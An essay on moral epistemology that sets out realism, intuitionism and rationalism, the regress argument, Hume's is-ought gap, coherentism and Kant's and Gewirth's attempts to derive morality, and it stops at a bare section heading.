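# Moral Realism and Intuition: Can Ethical Truths Be Known Without Argument?

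## What moral realists, intuitionists and rationalists disagree about

Almost everyone believes that it is wrong to punish a person known to be innocent. Moral epistemology is the study of how people can know, or justifiably believe, moral claims like this one. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. Intuitionists add that people can know some of these truths directly, without inferring them from anything else. One kind of rationalist disagrees, holding that a moral requirement needs a proof that starts from something every rational agent already has to accept.

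The most obvious argument against jailing innocent people is that it spreads fear and makes people trust the state less. But the British philosopher W. D. Ross, in *The Ethics of Punishment*, described a case where this argument may fail. A government cannot find the people committing a common crime, so it convicts innocent people on manufactured evidence. A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much good they produce, could defend these convictions if they did enough good, on the same principle that justifies punishing the guilty. Ross expected most people to revolt at this, and thought they would be right to see a difference in kind between punishing the innocent and punishing the guilty. On his account, someone who respects the rights of others keeps his own, while an offender forfeits much of that protection. This explains the difference, but one can still ask why anybody should believe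 that about rights.

Ross allowed that punishing an innocent man might turn out to be right if enough were at stake for society. But he insisted that innocence is a strong objection to punishment, and a different kind of objection from any loss of public benefit.

### What realists claim

Sayre-McCord (2013), in *Realism, Moral*, splits realism into two claims: people who make moral judgements purport to report facts, and some of those reports are true. Expressivists deny that moral judgements are reports and think "punishing the innocent is wrong" expresses an attitude. Error theorists agree that people are trying to report moral facts but think there are none.

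These two claims still leave room for a view that many realists would reject. Suppose "wrong" meant "forbidden by our agreements". Then plenty of moral reports would be true, yet people could make it right to frame the innocent by agreeing to it. Bedke's *Intuitionism in Ethics* therefore describes the realism of the intuitionist tradition more strictly, as the view that some moral facts are independent of the attitudes of any actual or hypothetical beings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) points out that not every definition includes this clause. The same encyclopedia's *Moral Anti-Realism* raises the worry that the clause makes realism too easy to refute, because the moral status of an act so often depends on somebody's intentions or pain. The strict definition can survive this worry if one reads it carefully. A realist can accept that whether a prison sentence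 hurts depends on the prisoner's mind, while denying that anyone's approval or disapproval determines whether the hurt counts against the sentence.

Moral realists disagree about what sort of facts moral facts are. Naturalists hold that moral properties are identical with, or reducible to, properties that the sciences study; for instance, one might say that to be good is to cause pleasure. Non-naturalists deny this. Philosophers have found it hard to define "natural". G. E. Moore, the Cambridge philosopher, first defined a natural property as one that could exist by itself in time, and later called this account "utterly silly and preposterous". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionism in Ethics* (2014), an entry by Philip Stratton-Lake that Bedke's has since replaced, offers a more workable test: a fact is natural if people can know it by purely empirical means. Zoologists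 may discover that lobsters feel pain when boiled, but if non-naturalists are right, no further experiment will show that boiling them is wrong.

Moore's main argument for non-naturalism, in *Principia Ethica* (1903), relies on what he called open questions. Someone who asks whether a widow was ever married has not understood the word "widow", so that question is closed. If "good" meant "causes pleasure", asking whether something that causes pleasure is good would be just as confused. But people can debate that without confusion. Moore concluded that the definition fails, and that every other naturalistic definition would fail for the same reason.

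William Frankena objected in 1939 that nobody can know this in advance from a few crude examples. A more damaging reply is that water is H2O, although nobody could learn this by reflecting on the word "water". A naturalist can therefore grant that "good" and "causes pleasure" differ in meaning and still hold that they refer to the same property. Stratton-Lake answers that the concept of water covers only surface features and we need chemistry to learn the rest, whereas we seem to know what goodness is from the concept itself. That may be so, but a naturalist will dispute it, and Moore's argument does not settle it.

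### What it takes to justify a belief

Some arguments about moral intuition concern whether it gives people knowledge, and others only whether it gives them any justification. A belief can be justified without being knowledge, as when a juror convicts an innocent defendant on forged evidence, with no hint of the forgery. The juror is justified in believing the defendant is guilty but doesn't know it, because it is false.

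The juror's justification is also inferential: it comes from other beliefs, about fingerprints and witnesses, and it fails if they do. Justification is non-inferential when it does not come from the justification of another belief. The juror's belief that the courtroom wall is green is justified in this way, because the wall looks green. The term describes where justification comes from, not how strong it is. If an usher mentions that the lamps are tinted, the juror has a defeater, which is information that removes or weakens a belief's justification.

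Two more distinctions are easy to confuse: one concerns how people know a truth, and the other concerns what makes it true. A truth is a priori if people can know it by thought or understanding, without evidence from the senses, and empirical if they need such evidence. A truth is analytic if it holds just because of what its words mean, as "a vixen is female" does, and synthetic if it does not.

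Analytic truths would be of little help in ethics. Ross quotes the philosopher F. H. Bradley: "Punishment is punishment only when it is deserved." If this were a definition, it would be impossible to punish the innocent, but a government could still lock them up and call it something else. The definition would not settle whether officials may lock up a person they know to be innocent. The belief that they may not is synthetic, so anyone who thinks people can know it a priori must accept that thought alone can reveal something substantive about how to act. Bedke asks what is special about the synthetic truths people can know this way, since they cannot know most synthetic truths a priori.

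### Two senses of "rationalism"

In one of its two senses, "rationalism" is the thesis that people know moral truths by reason, and not through a sense or a feeling. The English philosopher Samuel Clarke defended this view in 1706. In *Proposition I* of his discourse on natural religion, he compared a person who denies that right differs from wrong to a geometer who insists that a crooked line is straight. The Welsh minister Richard Price, in *How Do We Know What's Right?*, an extract from his *Review of the Principal Questions in Morals* (1758), held that we perceive right and wrong through the understanding. Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, claimed that moral knowledge involves the same trust in reason as mathematics, and that nobody could justify trusting reason in mathematics while distrusting it in ethics.

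The other thesis is that moral requirements must be established by argument. Its defenders, the rationalists, try to derive these requirements from what any rational agent must accept, without using moral premises. Immanuel Kant is the usual model, and Alan Gewirth made one of the best-known modern attempts. In the manufactured evidence case, a derivation would have to show that the official who frames an innocent person contradicts something that anyone who acts for reasons must accept.

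Clarke, Price and Ross were rationalists who thought moral knowledge comes from reason but denied that it requires a derivation. Clarke did offer arguments, but said that proving the difference between good and evil would have seemed "altogether a needless undertaking" if Thomas Hobbes and a few others had not denied it. Ross said he could not prove to doubters that a promise creates a moral claim, and could only ask them to reflect again. A doubter may fairly complain that this gives them nothing new to think about. The main disagreement between intuitionists and philosophers who want a derivation is whether anyone can offer the doubter more, and people on both sides may call themselves rationalists.

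### Realism without intuition, and intuition without non-naturalism

Realism is a view about what there is, and intuitionism is a view about how people come to know or justifiably believe it. A realist can reject intuition, as David Brink did in 1989 when he defended realism but held that moral beliefs are justified by cohering with one another and with everything else a person believes. On his view, the belief about the innocent prisoner has no special standing and is justified by how well it fits with the person's other beliefs.

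An intuitionist does not have to be a non-naturalist either. People knew that there was water in the glass long before anyone knew what water was made of. Similarly, someone might know directly that agony is bad even if badness turned out to be a natural property. For this reason, Bedke treats the epistemology as separable from the metaphysics, and notes that an intuitionist who is challenged about non-natural facts could give them up. The two views do tend to go together, though, because a philosopher who thinks that we cannot learn moral facts by observation or derivation has few options besides intuition and scepticism.

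Intuitionists can also hold a third optional view, "normative intuitionism", which says that there are several basic duties that do not reduce to one. Anthony Skelton's *Intuitionism* separates this from the view about knowledge. Price and Ross held both. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held only the view about knowledge, and used it to defend utilitarianism.

### From Clarke to the present

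Ethical intuitionism as a school began in Britain, largely in reaction to Hobbes, who had based duties between people on agreement. Clarke argued against him from his own premises. Hobbes admits that without agreements people would destroy one another, and that this would be an evil great enough to make it reasonable to agree to prevent it. Clarke replied that mutual destruction must then have been unreasonable before anybody agreed to anything, and so must one person's killing another without cause. The weak point in this argument is the word "evil", because Hobbes can say that destruction is bad for each person who fears it, which gives everyone a selfish reason to agree but implies nothing about what is fitting in itself. Clarke also asked where the duty to keep agreements comes from if all duty comes from agreements, and that objection is harder to answer.

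Price argued against Francis Hutcheson and David Hume, who traced moral judgement to feeling, or to a "moral sense" that works somewhat like taste. He conceded that feelings usually accompany moral judgements, but thought they resulted from seeing that an act is right, just as discovering a truth may bring pleasure. He also argued that if right and wrong were mere sensations, nobody could be mistaken about them, since one sensation is as genuine as another. This is a problem for a crude version of his opponents' view, but a more careful version can allow for mistakes by counting only the feelings people have when they are well informed and impartial.

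In the nineteenth century, utilitarians attacked intuitionism, partly on political grounds. John Stuart Mill thought that appeals to intuition let people treat inherited opinions as self-justifying: "There never was such an instrument devised for consecrating all deep seated prejudices." Skelton replies that people's abuse of a method does not make it false, and that Mill admitted that others had put the principle of utility to conservative uses. Mill also needed the premise that one person's happiness counts for as much as another's, and it is hard to see how observation could establish that. Sidgwick therefore accepted that utilitarianism rests on intuition, particularly the principle that a rational being should aim at good generally and not merely at some part of it, and he proposed tests for telling real self-evidence from mere opinion.

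According to Hurka's *Underivative Duty* (2014), non-naturalists dominated the theory of what moral claims mean and how people know them by the early twentieth century. They disagreed sharply about what is right. Moore thought that the right act is the one that produces the most good. H. A. Prichard, in *Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?* (1912), argued that people grasp their obligations immediately and that it is a mistake to try to prove them from the goodness of anything. Ross gave an example against Moore's view. Suppose that keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, and breaking it to help somebody else would produce 1,001. If only the total mattered, one should break the promise, but Ross doubted that anyone would really think so. He concluded that there are several prima facie duties, which are considerations that count for or against an act but that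 other considerations can outweigh.

Intuitionism fell into disrepute in the 1940s. Logical positivists had argued that a statement has factual meaning only if observation can test it, which left no room for moral truths that are both synthetic and a priori. Emotivists, who took moral language to express feelings, could explain moral talk without any such truths. Others found non-natural properties too strange to believe in, a complaint that J. L. Mackie later made famous. The positivists' test of meaning has since lost most of its supporters, and towards the end of the century intuitionism became respectable again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts Robert Audi, Jonathan Dancy, David Enoch, Michael Huemer, David McNaughton and Russ Shafer-Landau among the philosophers who now accept the label. Many of the newer intuitionists claim less than Price, who wrote of the mind perceiving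 moral truth itself. On the more common modern view, an intuition can be mistaken.

### The switch, the footbridge and the surgeon

Much of the recent argument concerns three invented cases. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. A bystander can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. Most people think the bystander may pull the lever. In the footbridge case, the trolley again threatens five people, but the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a bridge into its path, which will kill him. Most people think this is wrong. In the transplant case, a surgeon has five patients who will die without new organs. The surgeon could save all five by killing one healthy patient, who has not consented, and giving them the organs. Hardly anyone thinks the surgeon may do this.

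In each case one person dies and five live, so a theory on which only the number of survivors matters implies the same verdict in all of them. Common reactions differ between the cases, which is evidence against the theory for anyone who trusts those reactions, and a defender of the theory has to explain why they are unreliable. The government that manufactures evidence acts much like the surgeon, since both harm an innocent person as a means of protecting others.

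## Must moral argument start from something unargued?

The surgeon case counts against a theory only if people are right that the surgeon may not kill the healthy patient. A critic can ask what supports that belief, and then what supports the answer. Van Cleve points out in *Why Coherence Is not Enough* that philosophers have argued from this sort of regress since Aristotle. They usually conclude that some beliefs are justified without resting on others. Sceptics, following the ancient philosopher Sextus Empiricus, conclude that no belief is justified.

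Applied to morality, the argument runs:

1. If a moral belief is justified, it is justified either by inference from other beliefs or without inference.
2. Inference justifies a belief only if the premises are justified too.
3. If inference justifies a moral belief, at least one of the premises is moral.
4. So the moral premises behind an inferred moral belief form a chain. It goes on forever, circles back on itself, stops at a moral belief that is not justified, or stops at a moral belief that is justified without inference.
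5. A chain that goes on forever, circles, or stops at an unjustified belief justifies nothing.
6. So if any moral belief is justified, some moral belief is justified without inference.

Väyrynen (2008), in *Some Good and Bad News for Ethical Intuitionism*, calls a closely related argument the "standard argument" for intuitionism. It is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise.

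Suppose a man has promised to drive his neighbour to hospital, but when the morning comes he would rather stay in bed. His reason to go is that he promised. But that is only a fact about what he said, so it seems he also needs to believe that people should keep their promises, at least when nothing more urgent comes up. If someone asks why, he might answer that his neighbour turned down other lifts, and that it is wrong to let people rely on you and then fail them. If they ask why that is wrong, he might say that it hurts people, and that one should not hurt people just to stay in bed. Most people would struggle to go much further. He could keep giving new reasons, or he could say that this kind of hurt is wrong because it breaks faith with someone, which is roughly where he started. If he stops, then either his final belief is unjustified or its justification does not come from another belief.

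Hardly anyone thinks that an endless chain of reasons could justify a moral belief. Sparks (2018), in *Is, Ought, and the Regress Argument*, knows of no moral philosopher who defends one, although Peter Klein has defended endless chains of reasons in general. Contextualists such as Mark Timmons let the chain stop at an unjustified belief, provided that people in the relevant social setting share it. Arguments about promises usually work this way, since people in everyday life don't demand a proof that promises matter. But social settings are often corrupt, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Skepticism* (2002) objects, and in a slaveholding society the shared belief might be that some people may own others. The more serious challenges are to premise 3 and to the claim in premise 5 that circular chains justify nothing.

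### Hume's gap

David Hume complained in his *Treatise of Human Nature* that writers on morality begin with God or human affairs and then, without warning, start telling people what they ought to do. The word "ought", he wrote, "expresses some new relation or affirmation", and he asked how anyone could deduce it from premises of an entirely different kind. Pigden (1989), in *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics*, takes this to be a general point about deduction, that you cannot get out of a valid argument what you have not put in. The fact that the man promised does not logically entail that he ought to drive.

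The logician Arthur Prior defended Hume's principle in *Logic and the Basis of Ethics* (1949), but by 1960 he had changed his mind. He pointed out that if the English commonly drink tea, it follows that either the English commonly drink tea or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. The conclusion contains an "ought" that the premise lacks, yet the inference is valid, because a statement entails any disjunction that includes it.

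We seem to get from non-moral premises to a moral conclusion however we classify the disjunction "Either the English commonly drink tea or all New Zealanders ought to be shot." If it is moral, we have already deduced a moral conclusion from the non-moral premise that the English commonly drink tea. If it is not, we can combine it with another non-moral premise, that the English do not commonly drink tea, and deduce that all New Zealanders ought to be shot, which is certainly a moral conclusion.

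Nobody could use these arguments to decide what to do. The first concludes with a disjunction, from which you could infer that someone ought to be shot only if the argument's own premise were false. J. M. Shorter made a complaint of this sort in 1961, and Frank Jackson later restated Hume's principle so that Prior's examples no longer counted against it. Pigden, following Alasdair MacIntyre, objects that a principle revised to avoid counterexamples has little support beyond the fact that no new ones are currently known.

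Pigden has a better repair. If the English commonly drink tea, it also follows that either they commonly drink tea or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs. The inference stays valid whatever phrase of the right grammatical type replaces "ought to be shot", so Pigden calls the "ought" vacuous. He proves that in standard logic a predicate can appear non-vacuously in the conclusion of a valid argument only if it also appears in the premises. This also deals with the second half of Prior's dilemma, where the "ought" is not vacuous but already appears in one of the premises, inside the disjunction. The proof applies to "ought" only if "ought" behaves like an ordinary predicate and not like a logical word such as "not". Gerhard Schurz disputes this, and Pigden defends it against him in *On the Triviality of Hume's Law*.

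### Justification without entailment

Even if Pigden is right, his result is weaker than premise 3, because it concerns only what follows deductively. Most justified beliefs do not follow deductively from the evidence for them. Small footprints and droppings on a lawn can justify the belief that a hedgehog came by in the night, though they do not entail that one did. The fact that the man promised might justify the belief that he ought to go in the same way.

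Sparks argues that it can, and that philosophers have accepted premise 3 largely because they confuse justification with entailment. William Frankena, for example, held that anyone who calls an act wrong because it injures someone tacitly assumes that injurious acts are wrong. Sparks replies that hardly anyone believes this principle, since some injurious acts are permissible. One can add "other things being equal", but then it is unclear what the principle contributes, because we still have to judge whether other things are equal.

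Sparks also borrows a story from Lewis Carroll. A tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but not its conclusion. Achilles gets him to accept a further premise, that if the first premises are true then so is the conclusion. The tortoise still won't draw the conclusion, so Achilles needs another premise, and so on without end. At some point a reasoner has to move from premises to conclusion without first adding a premise that licenses the move. Sparks thinks people do this all the time in ethics, as when they learn that a woman dropped a bowling ball out of a window and conclude that she did something wrong.

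This is a good objection to premise 3, but it may not help someone who hoped to leave nothing unargued. Other people move just as smoothly from "he is a foreigner" to "his pain doesn't matter". Sparks says that moral philosophy has to find out which inferences are good, much as science has to find out which predictions to trust. That seems fair, but the moral philosopher will have to begin by trusting some inferences and not others. Frankena doubted that a rule allowing us to infer wrongness from injury differs in substance from the premise that injurious acts are wrong. Sparks points out that a premise can be true or false, whereas an inference is something people do and can have practical reasons for doing. Someone unsure whether harming animals is wrong might sensibly conclude, to be safe, that they shouldn't order the steak. But this conclusion seems to rely on the thought that one ought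 not to risk doing wrong. If Sparks is right, the regress argument does not establish that some moral *belief* is justified without inference, but we would still be relying on a moral step that nobody has argued for.

Premise 3 would also fail if Alan Gewirth could derive morality from what every agent must accept, because he intends those starting points to be non-moral.

### Could a definition close the gap?

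Pigden's proof concerns logical form and does not take account of the meanings of words. "Fritz has no wife" does not follow from "Fritz is a bachelor" by logical form alone, but anyone who knows the word "bachelor" can make the inference. If moral words have definitions in non-moral terms, we could infer duties from facts in the same way. Hume seems to have thought so. Pigden notes that Hume defined virtue as whatever gives a spectator "the pleasing sentiment of approbation", which would let us discover virtues by finding out what spectators approve of.

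Moore tried to rule out definitions like this with his open question argument, that people can sensibly debate whether pleasure is good. Prior thought the argument worked only against naturalists who present "only pleasure is good" as an important truth while treating it as true by definition. A naturalist who admits that the statement is trivial has made no mistake in logic. The quotation on Moore's title page, "everything is what it is, and not another thing", doesn't refute this naturalist either, because the naturalist agrees with it but denies that pleasantness is different from goodness.

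However, a consistent position can still leave the moral question unanswered. Suppose someone defines "he ought to" as "the rules of his society require him to". They can then prove from facts about his society that the man ought to drive his neighbour. But he can accept the proof and still wonder whether to do what the rules require, which is the question he wanted to answer.

Most naturalists now avoid defining goodness and say that it could be a natural property in the way that water is H2O. But this does not refute premise 3, because, as Pigden points out, a claim such as "goodness is pleasantness" can itself count as a moral premise. So naturalists and their opponents can agree about Hume's gap while disagreeing about what moral facts are.

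The naturalist still has to support the identity. Chemists could find out what water is because they could already tell, reliably enough, which samples were water. To find out what goodness is in a similar way, we would already need to be right about some good and bad things. A naturalist might instead argue that moral facts explain things we observe, as when historians say that slavery collapsed partly because it was unjust. This is not a deduction, so Hume's gap does not rule it out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sceptics usually reply that a non-moral description would explain the same observations equally well. The misery and anger of enslaved people may explain everything the injustice was supposed to explain. A naturalist can reply that the misery is part of the injustice, and may be right, but this is another moral claim that needs support.

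### Promises and protons

Nicholas Sturgeon, a naturalist, accepts Hume's gap but rejects the regress argument's assumption that all inferred knowledge must finally rest on knowledge that is not inferred. As Väyrynen explains his objection, ethics is far from the only subject with such a gap. Physicists cannot infer conclusions about unobservable particles from observations without assuming something about unobservable things, and inferring people's thoughts from their behaviour requires a similar assumption about minds. The regress argument would then apply to protons too, and we would have to conclude that either we know some facts about protons without inference or we know nothing about them. Neither is plausible.

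His favourite comparison is with a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." The thought comes at once, but it would be worthless without a great deal of background theory. Perhaps the driver's thought that he had better get up is like this.

To answer this objection, an intuitionist has to identify a difference between the two subjects, such as that observation can support beliefs about protons in a way that non-moral facts cannot support beliefs about right and wrong. Väyrynen thinks there may be a difference, because perhaps people can perceive that an act is wrong, or know a general moral principle just by understanding it, but have no such access to particles. Whether people can do either is unsettled, and Väyrynen concludes that support for intuitionism should be conditional for now.

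### Beliefs that support one another

Coherentists deny that justification has to run in a chain. On their view, the driver's belief that he should keep his promise is justified because it fits with his other beliefs, such as those about trust, what he owes his neighbour, and how badly he was treated when somebody let him down. These beliefs in turn get some of their support from the belief about promises, so no belief has to come first. Sayre-McCord, in *Coherentist Epistemology and Moral Theory*, adds that a coherentist can accept Hume's gap, because the moral beliefs a person already has can make facts relevant to their other moral beliefs.

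This theory of justification is easy to confuse with reflective equilibrium, a procedure John Rawls described in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). The driver would start with his considered judgements, the ones he makes when he is well informed, calm and has nothing to gain. These would not include his view at six in the morning that promises are overrated. He then looks for principles that fit his considered judgements. If he tries "always keep your promises", he will probably change it when he passes an injured cyclist on the way to his neighbour's house and sees that stopping to help would mean breaking his promise. But he might find a principle so convincing that he gives up a judgement instead. In the "wide" version of the method, he also considers rival principles, the arguments for them, and any relevant psychology or economics. He keeps revising his judgements and principles until everything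 fits.

Someone can use this procedure without being a coherentist. Sayre-McCord notes that some philosophers value it as a good way of finding justified beliefs but think that something other than coherence justifies those beliefs.

Reflective equilibrium does not obviously avoid relying on intuitions. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, defends it because he thinks nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, so we have to appeal to judgement somewhere. Lenman (2015), in *Scepticism about Intuition*, calls this reliance on judgement "methodological intuitionism" and thinks it is very hard to avoid. He stresses that considered judgements are not gut reactions. The utilitarian Peter Singer attacks appeals to intuition, yet his own argument relies on the thought that five deaths are worse than one.

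Still, considered judgements need not be intuitions in the strict sense, since a person may have inferred them, and philosophers disagree about how much weight they should get. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* contrasts Catherine Elgin, who gives initial judgements a presumption in their favour, with Michael DePaul, who would let a person abandon them all after something like a religious conversion. If Elgin is right, some beliefs have a little credibility before anyone checks how they fit with the others, which looks like a modest form of non-inferential justification. DePaul's view makes it harder to see what distinguishes a coherent set of moral beliefs from a coherent piece of fiction, a complaint made by the philosopher Richard Brandt. He argued that a person's confidence in a judgement does not make it credible.

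In *Moral Knowledge*, a chapter of *Ethical Intuitionism*, Michael Huemer (2005) argues that coherentism poses little threat to intuitionism. His own view is that the way things seem gives us some justification for believing them. But even coherentists have to give perception a role in justifying beliefs, since otherwise we could learn as much about the world from a consistent novel as from looking out of the window. If they can do that, Huemer sees no reason why they could not give intuition a role in the same way.

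Coherentists can answer that we should trust our eyes because of other things we believe, including a good theory of how eyes work and when they mislead us. We have no comparable theory of how moral intuitions come to be right. Huemer could fairly reply that people trusted their eyes long before they knew any optics, and that they needed their eyes to learn it. So the comparison with perception has some force, but it depends on whether intuition deserves the same initial trust.

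The worst problem for coherentists is that prejudices can cohere. A slaveowner might believe that the people he owns are unfit for freedom, that they are better off with a master, and that those who run away are ungrateful. These beliefs support one another. Wide reflective equilibrium would require him to consider evidence about the abilities of the people he has enslaved, and he would then have to give up much of this system. But suppose he also believes that only the interests of his own class matter. No discovery about anyone's abilities would contradict that belief, and he could adjust his other moral beliefs to fit it.

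Sayre-McCord accepts that a person brought up in a sufficiently distorted environment could be justified in holding repugnant views, though he suspects that most people who hold such views are ignoring evidence against them. This is reasonable if justification depends on the evidence a person has, since a juror who convicts on forged evidence can be justified too. But Sayre-McCord also denies that coherence alone is a reason to think our views true. A realist who wants to say that a slaveowner is wrong about the moral facts, and that we are in a position to know it, will want more than this. The realist could naturally add that some judgements, such as that the suffering of enslaved people matters, carry weight of their own. Anyone who adds this accepts that some judgements are justified without inference, but the slaveowner can claim that the judgements he starts from are justified in the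 same way.

### Intuitionism or scepticism

If the regress argument is sound, then either some moral belief is justified without inference or no moral belief is justified. To derive intuitionism from this, Väyrynen adds the premise that we have some moral knowledge. The sceptic in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead adds the premise that no moral belief is justified without inference, and concludes that nobody is justified in believing that promises bind, or that it is wrong to torture babies for fun. Both arguments are valid, and the regress argument does not establish which added premise we should accept.

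It also doesn't show what would justify a belief that ends the chain. The justification might come from understanding the belief's content, or from perceiving that some act is wrong. Reliabilists think it is enough that the belief came from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Fanselow, in *Self-Evidence and Disagreement in Ethics*, says that any such belief must be justified and must not need further beliefs to justify it. When the driver runs out of reasons for keeping his promise, he may have reached a belief that meets both conditions, or just a belief he has never had to defend.

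## Can morality be derived from what every agent must accept?

The man who promised to drive his neighbour to hospital eventually ran out of reasons for keeping his promise. An intuitionist thinks he may then have reached something he can know without a reason. Philosophers who try to derive morality hope to give him one more reason, one he cannot reject. They start from the fact that he acts for reasons, which he can hardly deny while deciding what to do, and try to show that this already commits him to morality. If they succeeded, they could also answer the slaveowner whose prejudices all support one another, because he acts for reasons too.

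### Kant and the fact of reason

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant set out to find and establish the supreme principle of morality. Most "oughts" depend on what a person wants. A student who wants to pass an exam ought to revise, but this no longer applies if she gives up on the exam. Kant called such requirements hypothetical imperatives. He thought moral requirements were categorical, meaning that they apply to people whatever they want. In his best-known statement of the categorical imperative, Kant tells people to act only on maxims (principles they adopt as rules for action) that they could also will to be universal laws. An official who frames innocent people whenever it is useful could hardly will that all officials do so, since manufactured evidence works only while courts mostly trust the evidence presented to them.

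This may describe what morality requires, but it does not show that morality binds anybody. Kant admitted that morality might be a "figment of the brain". In the last part of the *Groundwork* he argued that people deciding what to do have to think of themselves as free, and that a free will is a will under the moral law. He concluded that anyone who makes decisions has to regard himself as bound by that law.

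Three years later, in the *Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant seems to have changed direction. He wrote that our consciousness of the moral law is a "fact of reason", which we cannot infer from anything we knew before, and he now argued from the law to freedom. In his example, a prince orders a man to give false testimony against someone honest, and threatens to execute him if he refuses. The man may not know whether he would refuse, but Kant thought the man must admit that he could, and that he knows this because he knows he ought to.

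Many readers think Kant gave up on deriving morality. According to David Sussman's *From Deduction to Deed* (2008), the moral law in the later book "neither needs nor admits of a deduction". Others have dismissed Kant's appeal to a fact of reason as "footstamping" and "moralistic bluster". If Sussman is right, Kant ended up close to Price and Ross, who also thought that reason reveals moral truths without proving them.

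Kleingeld (2010), in *Moral consciousness and the ‘fact of reason’*, defends a more ambitious reading. She thinks the fact is "of reason" because reason produces it. People who deliberate seriously ask both how to get what they want and whether it is worth getting. To ask the second question, they rely on a standard that does not depend on their inclinations, and Kant's "fact" is their consciousness of this standard. On this reading, Kant still begins with deliberation and not with moral conviction, although he reverses the order of freedom and the moral law. Ware, in *Kant’s deductions of morality and freedom*, denies that Kant reversed anything, but his reason does little to support a derivation of morality, because he thinks the argument of the *Groundwork* already relied on a moral idea.

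On Kleingeld's reading, Kant argues for his position rather than merely insisting on it. The weak step is from there being some standard beyond my inclinations to its being Kant's. Someone might ask whether his present desires are worth satisfying and conclude that he should do whatever is best for himself over his whole life. To rule this out, Kant needs his earlier claim that a standard independent of inclination can consist only in the form of a universal law. An egoist will not accept this premise, and Kleingeld does not claim to have vindicated the whole argument.

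### Gewirth's argument

Alan Gewirth, who taught at the University of Chicago, made a more explicit attempt in *Reason and Morality* (1978). He conducts the whole argument from the point of view of someone who is acting, and asks what this person must accept in order not to contradict the fact that he is an agent. Gewirth called this the "dialectically necessary method". Suppose an official is about to frame an innocent man in order to bring down crime. Following the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)*, we can have the official reason like this:

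1. I am acting voluntarily for a purpose.
2. I regard my purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods, and I must have them.
5. So other people ought not to interfere with them. In other words, I have a right to them.
6. The ground of my claim is simply that I am an agent with purposes.
7. So every agent has a right to freedom and well-being.

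The official cannot then consistently think that he may frame the innocent man, who is an agent too and will lose his freedom.

In step 2, calling an action "good" means only that the agent thinks it worth doing by some standard of his own. A burglar regards breaking into a house as good in this sense. Freedom means being able to control what one does by unforced choice. Well-being includes life, health and food, not losing what one already has through theft or broken promises, and having the means to achieve more, such as education and income. Income looks doubtful, since a hermit can pursue his purposes without one. But a mountaineer and someone who grows tomatoes both need to be alive and able to choose, and Gewirth could run the argument on those two needs alone.

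An agent may also not want to go on acting. Someone risking his life for a cause, for example, may accept the loss of every later purpose. Beyleveld, in *Transcendental Arguments for a Categorical Imperative as Arguments from Agential Self-Understanding*, therefore qualifies the claim by saying that an agent must accept that he ought to defend what he needs for acting unless he is willing to accept damage to his ability to act. Agents can thus waive the rights derived from the argument.

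Gewirth called his conclusion the Principle of Generic Consistency. It requires every agent to respect the freedom and well-being of the people his actions affect, as rights equal to his own. He must also help people who cannot secure these goods for themselves, if he can do so without a comparable loss to himself.

Strictly, Gewirth concludes that every rational agent must *hold* that all agents have these rights. He did not infer that people have rights from the fact that they are agents, which would have run into Hume's gap. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this makes no practical difference, because nobody could have a better reason to respect a principle than being unable to reject it consistently. It does matter to a realist, because a belief that no agent could give up might still be false. Beyleveld accepts that the method gives no support to moral truths that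 hold independently of agency. So even if Gewirth's argument is sound, moral realism could be false, though the official could not consistently deny that others have these rights.

### Does needing something give you a right to it?

Most critics accept Gewirth's first four steps, or something near them, and attack the fifth. In a game of chess, I may need my queen to win. I will do everything I can to keep it, but I don't think my opponent ought to leave it alone. The official could think about his freedom in the same way. He needs it and will fight anyone who tries to lock him up, but he thinks they do nothing wrong in trying.

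Gewirth replied that this is inconsistent. If the official denies that he has a right to freedom, he accepts that others may leave him without it. But he has already said that he must have it, so he cannot accept that.

But I can refuse to accept something in two ways. I can be determined to prevent it, or I can judge that other people may not do it. If the official needs his freedom to achieve anything, it makes sense for him to refuse in the first way, as I do with my queen, but Gewirth's argument works only if he refuses in the second. The official might also refuse to say that others are *permitted* to take his freedom, because he may think that nothing is either permitted or forbidden, and that people only want things and get in one another's way.

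### From my right to everyone's

If the official does claim a right, however, Gewirth has a neat argument that he must extend it to everyone. If the official said he had the right because he is clever or because he protects society, he would have to admit that he would lose it if he became stupid or changed jobs. He cannot admit this, because step 5 requires him to claim the right simply as an agent, whatever else is true of him. So he must hold that being an agent is enough, and therefore that the innocent man, who is also an agent, has the right too.

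This works against someone who has claimed a right in the full sense, one that puts other people under a duty. But at step 5 the official has only claimed what the encyclopedia calls a "prudential" right, based on his own interest in succeeding. It is not obvious that prudential claims generalise in the way Gewirth needs. Two people on a sinking boat with one life jacket may each think, "I ought to get the jacket." Consistency requires each to admit that the other has equally good grounds for thinking the same about himself, but it does not require either to think that the *other* ought to get it.

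So the two contested steps are hard to defend together. If the official's "right" demands little of other people, it is fairly easy to show that he must claim it, but not much follows when everyone else claims one too. If it imposes a real duty on others, generalising it does produce a morality, but an egoist has no reason to claim it.

Several critics, including E. J. Bond and Bernard Williams, have objected that the official needs his own freedom but not the innocent man's. Beyleveld thinks they have misread the argument. On his account, it depends on the fact that an agent cannot coherently reject the claim that he ought to protect what he needs, and not on the need itself. He also argues for the conclusion in another way. To protect his freedom, the official needs the innocent man not to interfere with it, so he must hold that the man ought not to interfere. But this demand makes sense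 only if the man could accept it without denying that he is an agent himself. The official may therefore demand only what is compatible with whatever the innocent man must claim for himself.

That would close the gap if Beyleveld were right that a demand on other people must be one they could accept. This is plausible for demands we try to justify to others. But an egoist isn't trying to justify anything to the innocent man, and it is hard to see how the egoist contradicts himself by not trying.

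### What a computer can check

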